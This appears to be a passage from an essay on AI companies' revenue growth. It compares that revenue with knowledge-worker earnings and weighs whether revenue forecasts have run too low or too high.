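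Patel compares AI companies' revenue with what knowledge workers earn. He put those earnings at tens of trillions of dollars a year and the revenue four orders of magnitude lower. This overstated the gap, since $30 billion is about a thousandth of $30 trillion. OpenAI's run rate is now about $50 billion, and Anthropic's third quarter comes to $68 billion at an annual rate. Together they make about 1/250 of $30 trillion, which is still tiny and is compatible with models that can't do most jobs. But if revenue kept growing fourfold a year, it would close the gap in about four years. Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, which takes only one more doubling, so this forecast may turn out too cautious.

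Revenue can also grow quickly without many people changing how they work. A software company that spends heavily on coding agents adds a lot of revenue but counts as one firm in an adoption survey. Some revenue doesn't come from ordinary use. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its terms of service supplied 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue, and Mint thinks these probably include other AI companies training models on Claude's answers. So "useful" in Patel's remark probably covers two things that forecasters got wrong in opposite directions. They underestimated how much the heaviest users would spend and overestimated how much everyone else's work would change.

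It isn't clear that revenue forecasts will keep coming out too low. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. A forecast that extended the second quarter's pace for a year would have predicted a 33-fold rise, while growth of 47% a quarter gives a little more than a fourfold rise. Benchmark forecasters made the same kind of mistake after o3. OpenAI's missed projection may be an early example of a revenue forecast that was too high, although two flat months at one company could also be a pause before its next model.
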